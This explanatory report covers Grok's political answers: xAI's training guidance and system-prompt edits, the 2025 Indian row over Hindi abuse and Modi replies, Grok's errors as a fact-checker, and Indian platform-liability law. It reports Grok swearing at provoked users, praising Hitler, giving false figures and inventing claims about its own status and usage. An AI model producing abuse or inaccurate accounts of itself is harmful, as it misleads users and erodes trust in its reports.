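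A second explanation is that Grok learned its politics from other chatbots. Their output was common on the web by the time xAI trained Grok 3, and if Musk's later admission about distillation covers this version, xAI also trained it directly on OpenAI's output. The death-penalty answers fit this explanation badly, because ChatGPT refused to name anyone and a close imitation of it should have refused too. Grok could have picked up another model's political leanings without its refusals, but we would then need to explain why it picked up only the leanings.

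Others guessed that xAI had hardly tried to steer the model. In their view, Musk believed that rival companies had deliberately trained their chatbots to be "woke", and expected a model without such training to be neutral. xAI then used standard methods, and the model's answers reflected the usual leanings of web text.

Business Insider's investigation, published that same month, counts against this. It drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI had told its "tutors", the people who rate and write answers for training, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In their guide, xAI marked down an answer about racism against white people because it said "yes" and then added a "however". Late in 2024 xAI also began a project on "political neutrality", in which tutors challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism and adjusted its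 replies. Four workers felt the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, while another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work".

xAI did try to steer the model, but perhaps not on the questions that embarrassed the company. The published examples from the guide concern race, gender, immigration and diversity quotas. Only one of its ten principles mentions Musk, and it forbids Grok to impersonate him unless a user asks. Another principle was to "minimize equivocation". Raters who follow that rule will reward straight answers, which may help to explain why Grok 3 gave a name when a user demanded one. The most likely explanation is that the model learned hostile associations from web text and that its training discouraged hedging.

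### Later edits to the prompt

Later incidents showed more clearly how much prompt edits could change Grok's answers. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on X. xAI again blamed an employee, saying they had made an "unauthorised modification" against company policy, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

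The New York Times tested the effect more systematically that September. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used earlier. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With a July prompt that called for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

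Some of the edits followed complaints from Musk. WBUR (2025) reported that after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates".

Editing the prompt did not give xAI full control over Grok's answers, however. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the Times's questions, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduced a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".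 His solution was to train a new model on more selective data.

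## The row in India over abusive Hindi and replies about Modi

In March 2025 Grok's answers set off another political dispute, in India. X had just begun letting users question Grok in public threads. Within days Grok was swearing at people in Hindi and telling them that Rahul Gandhi, the best-known opposition leader, was more honest than Prime Minister Narendra Modi. India's IT ministry then contacted X, though nearly all reports of this relied on unnamed officials.

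### Public replies and borrowed abuse

Musk announced on 7 March that "Ask @grok is now live" (KOCPC, 2025). Anyone who wrote "@grok" in a reply could get a public answer in the same thread. In February, people who had coaxed Grok into an embarrassing answer had to share a screenshot, but now X published the answer under Grok's name. Rohit Kumar, a founding partner at the policy organisation The Quantum Hub, thought this integration made content harder to filter, according to Firstpost.

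The account very probably ran on Grok 3. The BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* names that model, Storyboard18 described it as the latest version and available on X, and heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* linked the account's multilingual answers to the Grok 3 update. None of them cites xAI on which model answered tagged posts.

When Grok replies in a public thread, the text it has to continue includes the user's insults. People online often answer abuse with abuse, so an insult is a likely reply from a model trained on their conversations. People who ask casually also tend to like casual answers, so matching a user's tone usually works well, and the model has to learn separately that swearing is an exception.

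Suppose that, without that training, a model would write abuse in 1 percent of its replies to polite questions and 50 percent of its replies to abusive ones. If the training cuts the odds of abuse fiftyfold in both cases, polite users get abuse about once in 5,000 replies and abusive users about once in 50. With thousands of people provoking the model in public, some will get abuse even though the training worked fairly well.

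xAI had also advertised Grok as having "a rebellious streak", and whatever it taught the model about swearing in English may have carried over poorly to Hindi typed in Latin letters. (The "unhinged" personality belonged to voice mode, so it doesn't explain written replies.) Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the technology policy site MediaNama, told the BBC that Grok mirrored the tone of X because it had learned from "the entirety of X". xAI never disclosed its training data in that detail, but the general explanation is sound.

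The craze began when a user called Toka asked Grok to name their "10 best mutuals", meaning people who follow each other on X. When Grok did not answer, Toka asked again and added a Hindi expletive, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Goes Desi, Unleashes Hindi Slang And Sassy Comebacks*. Grok's reply, dated 15 March and reproduced in The Tribune's *X Chatbot Grok spawns meme fest after its Hindi replies*, opened with an expletive and told Toka to "chill kar" (roughly, "relax"). It then listed ten accounts, supposedly chosen by number of mentions.

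Grok later wrote, in the BBC's translation, "I was just having fun, but lost control." OECD's *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* collects several headlines that quote the Hindi original. A model trained on people's writing can easily produce what a person might write after such an outburst, so this apparent confession does not explain the cause.

The BBC reported that the response had two million views. Indian users began asking Grok about cricket, Bollywood and politics, and the Delhi police asked it whether it had ever got a traffic ticket.

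### Gandhi, Modi and the "PR machine"

The best-known political reply also dates from 15 March. *Unfiltered with Grok*, Kapoor's (2025) article for the German broadcaster DW, reports that a satirical account asked, "who is honest, Narendra Modi or Rahul Gandhi?" Grok took five minutes to answer, and other users called it a coward while they waited. It then wrote that it was "not afraid of anyone" and picked Gandhi, citing "public perception trends" and less baggage on transparency. Telangana Today printed more of the post, including a reference to PM CARES, a relief fund.

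The question made Grok choose between two names, much like the forced choices that had embarrassed xAI in February. Grok's bravado probably came from the thread, since a model is more likely to write that it isn't afraid when the preceding posts include the word "coward". When a user joked that federal investigators would soon be at Grok's door, it answered that it was "not scared of any raids" either. Grok's answer to the question relied on public perception, which is at best indirect evidence of a politician's honesty, and cited no poll.

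Grok called Modi a "PR machine" in an answer about his press conferences. Telangana Today's *Grok calls PM Narendra Modi a ‘PR Machine’* (2025) reported that Grok said Modi had held only one press meeting since 2014, in 2019, and had let his colleague Amit Shah do the talking. It added that Modi preferred interviews that "often seem scripted". This reply was more useful than the one about honesty, because readers could check the claims about press conferences even if they disagreed with the label.

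In other answers, Grok went further and called Modi one of the most communal politicians in India, where the word describes someone who stirs up hostility between religious groups. It also published a list of lies it attributed to him, according to an opinion article in the Deccan Herald. In another thread, a user asked which politicians and media channels Grok would jail for spreading communal hatred. After someone else swore at it for staying silent, Grok replied in Hindi and named Modi first, The Wire reported.

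Modi's critics and Indian liberals were delighted, partly because Grok gave people a way to air criticism without stating it themselves. Pratik Sinha, founder of the fact-checking site Alt News, told the BBC, "Asking Grok questions will not put anyone in trouble." Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation told DW that people who are afraid to say certain things feel safer asking a chatbot.

Supporters of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) objected, then questioned Grok themselves. According to Waghre (2025), in *X in India*, they asked for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts, and one list included a stand-up comedian who rarely commented on politics. Grok often disputed the premises of their questions. Waghre thought its answers mostly leaned away from right-wing views but noted that nobody had done a statistical analysis. Amit Malviya, who runs the BJP's online operation, declined to comment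 to the BBC and DW.

Joyojeet Pal, who studies politics on social media at the University of Michigan, told the BBC that the loudest voices on X are right-wing, but that the larger body of text Grok was trained on is probably more balanced and often contradicts them. This explanation for the lean in Grok's replies also fits the February answers.

### Grok as a fact-checker

Many users mistakenly treated these replies as fact-checks. DW questioned Grok, telling it to be brief, accurate and unfiltered, and checked its answers. Grok wrote that communal violence had fallen 7 percent since 2017, but DW found that it had risen. National figures showed a dip until 2019 and an increase in 2020, and a research centre counted 84 percent more such violence in 2024 than in 2023. Grok also gave India's press freedom rank correctly as 159th in one answer but as 150th in another.

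The false claim about violence and the wrong press ranking both favoured the government, so not all of Grok's errors went against it. DW also noticed that most answers relied on media reports and posts on X. Gupta warned that a chatbot can present a few such reports as a general consensus. Earlier versions had made serious errors too. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, five American secretaries of state complained to Musk in August 2024 that Grok had repeatedly given false ballot deadlines.

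Grok's opinions were no more reliable than its factual claims. IANS's *'Data over dynasties'* reports that when a user asked Grok in April 2026 whom it would vote for as an Indian citizen, it chose Modi over Gandhi, citing infrastructure and economic growth. X had newer models by then and the question was different, so this doesn't show that Grok 3 contradicted itself. The differing answers are still a good reason not to treat either as a finding about the two men.

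Although Grok could be wrong, people kept asking it, partly because it was fast and often nothing else was available. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts users had asked Grok to verify and found that 84.4 percent had no Community Note, the short correction that volunteers can attach to a post on X. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, but X never displays such notes, so users who wanted confirmation could hardly get it from anyone but Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) likewise found an overlap with Community Notes on only 7,745 of 69,157 posts, or about 11 percent.

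### What the ministry did

On 19 March the news agency PTI reported that the IT ministry was in touch with X and wanted to know why Grok had used abusive language. The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses*, which carried the PTI report, quoted the agency's sources as saying, "They are engaging with us." Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) cited a report by the television channel CNBC-TV18 that the government had asked X to explain the responses and provide information on Grok's training data.

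Two days later, the Hindustan Times article *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* (Agrawal, 2025) reported that the ministry had sent no formal communication or notice. According to The Wire, an official told The Hindu that the ministry was "examining if any law has been violated", and the paper reported that the ministry objected mainly to the profanity.

These accounts are compatible, because officials can ask a company about training data by telephone without sending a notice. Such informal contact is the most likely explanation. Without a published letter, outsiders cannot establish the motive. *Govt seeks clarifications from xAI following controversial responses by Grok* (Singh, 2025), a report for the financial news service Informist, cited its own sources and linked the inquiry to Grok's statements about Modi and the BJP. It also named xAI, rather than X, as the company that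 had to answer. The Hindu's account of the objections is more specific, but officials who disliked the political replies would have had good reason to talk about swearing instead.

Grok also posted that the Indian government had "asked X about my replies & training data today", and that this might have caused "a brief glitch". The post is not independent confirmation of the inquiry, because Grok could search X and the web, where reports with the same two details were already circulating. Grok gave the time as 10:24 a.m. Pacific, about an hour and a half after Informist's story came out. Citing both CNBC-TV18 and Grok would probably count one report twice. Nothing suggests that the model could see xAI's correspondence, and the "glitch" looks like a guess.

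Grok was unreliable even about its own features. On the day the tagging feature launched, it wrote that users could continue a conversation without tagging it again, but when heise online tried this, it got no reply. Informist nonetheless printed Grok's estimate that it had answered 350,000 to 500,000 questions in India in a week. Grok later gave DW a total of "tens of millions" since launch, which DW could not verify.

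The Times of India quoted a government source as saying that users whose questions led to "inflammatory" responses might face criminal action. Waghre considered both this and the government's open reliance on informal conversations deeply concerning, because they bypass the procedures that protect citizens. A formal notice would have named a law and given X something to contest.

### Who is liable for a chatbot's reply?

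Officials told the Hindustan Times that a key question was whether responsibility lay with the user who wrote the prompt, the company that made the model, or the platform that offered it. One official complained that the prompts behind Grok's replies were not always visible. This matters because a user who swears at Grok to get an insult back contributes much more to the result than one who asks about press conferences.

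Platforms usually rely on the safe harbour in section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which protects an "intermediary" from liability for third-party information if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must not select or modify what it transmits, must exercise due diligence, and must remove unlawful material once it has proper notice. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) explains that the Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of others.

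X stores a user's insult on that user's behalf, but an insult posted by Grok has no outside author in the usual sense. The user supplied the question, xAI's model generated the words, and X published them from the service's own account. In mid-March X could still argue that xAI was a separate company and therefore a third party. That argument was much weaker by early April, because xAI had bought X. The remaining defence is that the user is the real author, which is plausible if the user dictates a sentence but far less so if the user asks an open question.

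The ministry had already faced this problem in February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini answered that Modi was implementing policies that "some experts have characterized as fascist". Some later accounts shortened this to Gemini calling Modi a fascist, which is a stronger claim. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, publicly accused Google of breaking criminal law and rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, as he had over an answer by Google's Bard in November 2023. Waghre points out that he never explained how. The rule lists material that intermediaries should keep *users* from sharing, so it too fits a chatbot's output poorly.

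Within weeks of the Gemini answer, the ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It dropped that requirement after widespread criticism.

The government's response to Grok was much milder, although Grok's replies about Modi were blunter than Gemini's. No minister publicly accused X of a crime, and officials talked about language rather than politics. Waghre connects the change of tone to Musk's closeness to the Trump administration and his business interests in India, where Starlink had just announced partnerships with the two largest telecom companies. That is a reasonable inference, but the ministry may also have remembered how badly its 2024 order was received.

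### X's lawsuit over content blocking

In the same week, news broke that X was suing the Indian government in the Karnataka High Court. The suit was not a response to the Grok inquiry, though some reports conflated the two. The court had briefly heard the case on 17 March, two days before the first reports of the ministry's contact with X, according to Newslaundry's *X moves Karnataka HC over takedown orders through govt portal* (2025).

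The suit concerns posts by users, which Indian officials can get removed in two ways (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Section 69A of the Act lets the government order blocking on specified grounds, with procedural safeguards. Section 79(3)(b) withdraws safe harbour from a platform that fails to remove unlawful material after the government notifies it. X argued that officials were using the second provision to block posts with fewer safeguards, partly through an online portal called Sahyog. The railways department, for instance, had issued seven such orders since December over posts about problems such as overcrowded trains.

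Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. He held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) called the reasoning weak because the constitution's guarantee of equality covers foreign companies. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticised the 351-page judgment for giving "lip service" to the limits on restricting speech.

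X appealed. According to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026), X told the court that it had complied with 91 percent of the government's removal requests in the first half of 2025 (26,641 of 29,118).

The appeal is still undecided. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted it and three related cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). In September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely because of the Supreme Court's order, Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal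 Sine Die* reported.

### From informal talks to formal notices

The March inquiry does not appear to have led to a notice, a penalty or a prosecution. When DW asked the ministry and xAI about Grok in April, neither replied. The ministry published no findings on why Grok swore and no answer to the question it had raised about liability.

The ministry acted very differently in January 2026, after people used Grok to make obscene images of women. On 2 January it sent X a formal notice demanding that the company remove the images and review Grok's safeguards within 72 hours, according to OECD's *Indian Government Orders X to Address AI-Generated Obscene Content on Grok* (2026). The ministry threatened legal consequences for the platform, its responsible officers and offending users, according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis (2026). It also warned that X would lose its safe harbour under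 section 79 if it neglected its duties. The ministry thus treated X as an intermediary with safe harbour to lose, but did not settle whether Grok's output had ever qualified for that protection.

X replied that it was "in compliance" with Indian law, an official said in LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law* (2026). It blamed misuse by users, not a design flaw, Storyboard18 reported. Dissatisfied officials sent a second notice. They complained that X had promised to punish users but had not clearly explained how it would stop Grok from producing the images, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*. By 11 January X had admitted a mistake, removed content and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to press coverage collected in OECD's *X Removes Obscene AI-Generated Content After Government Warning* (2026).
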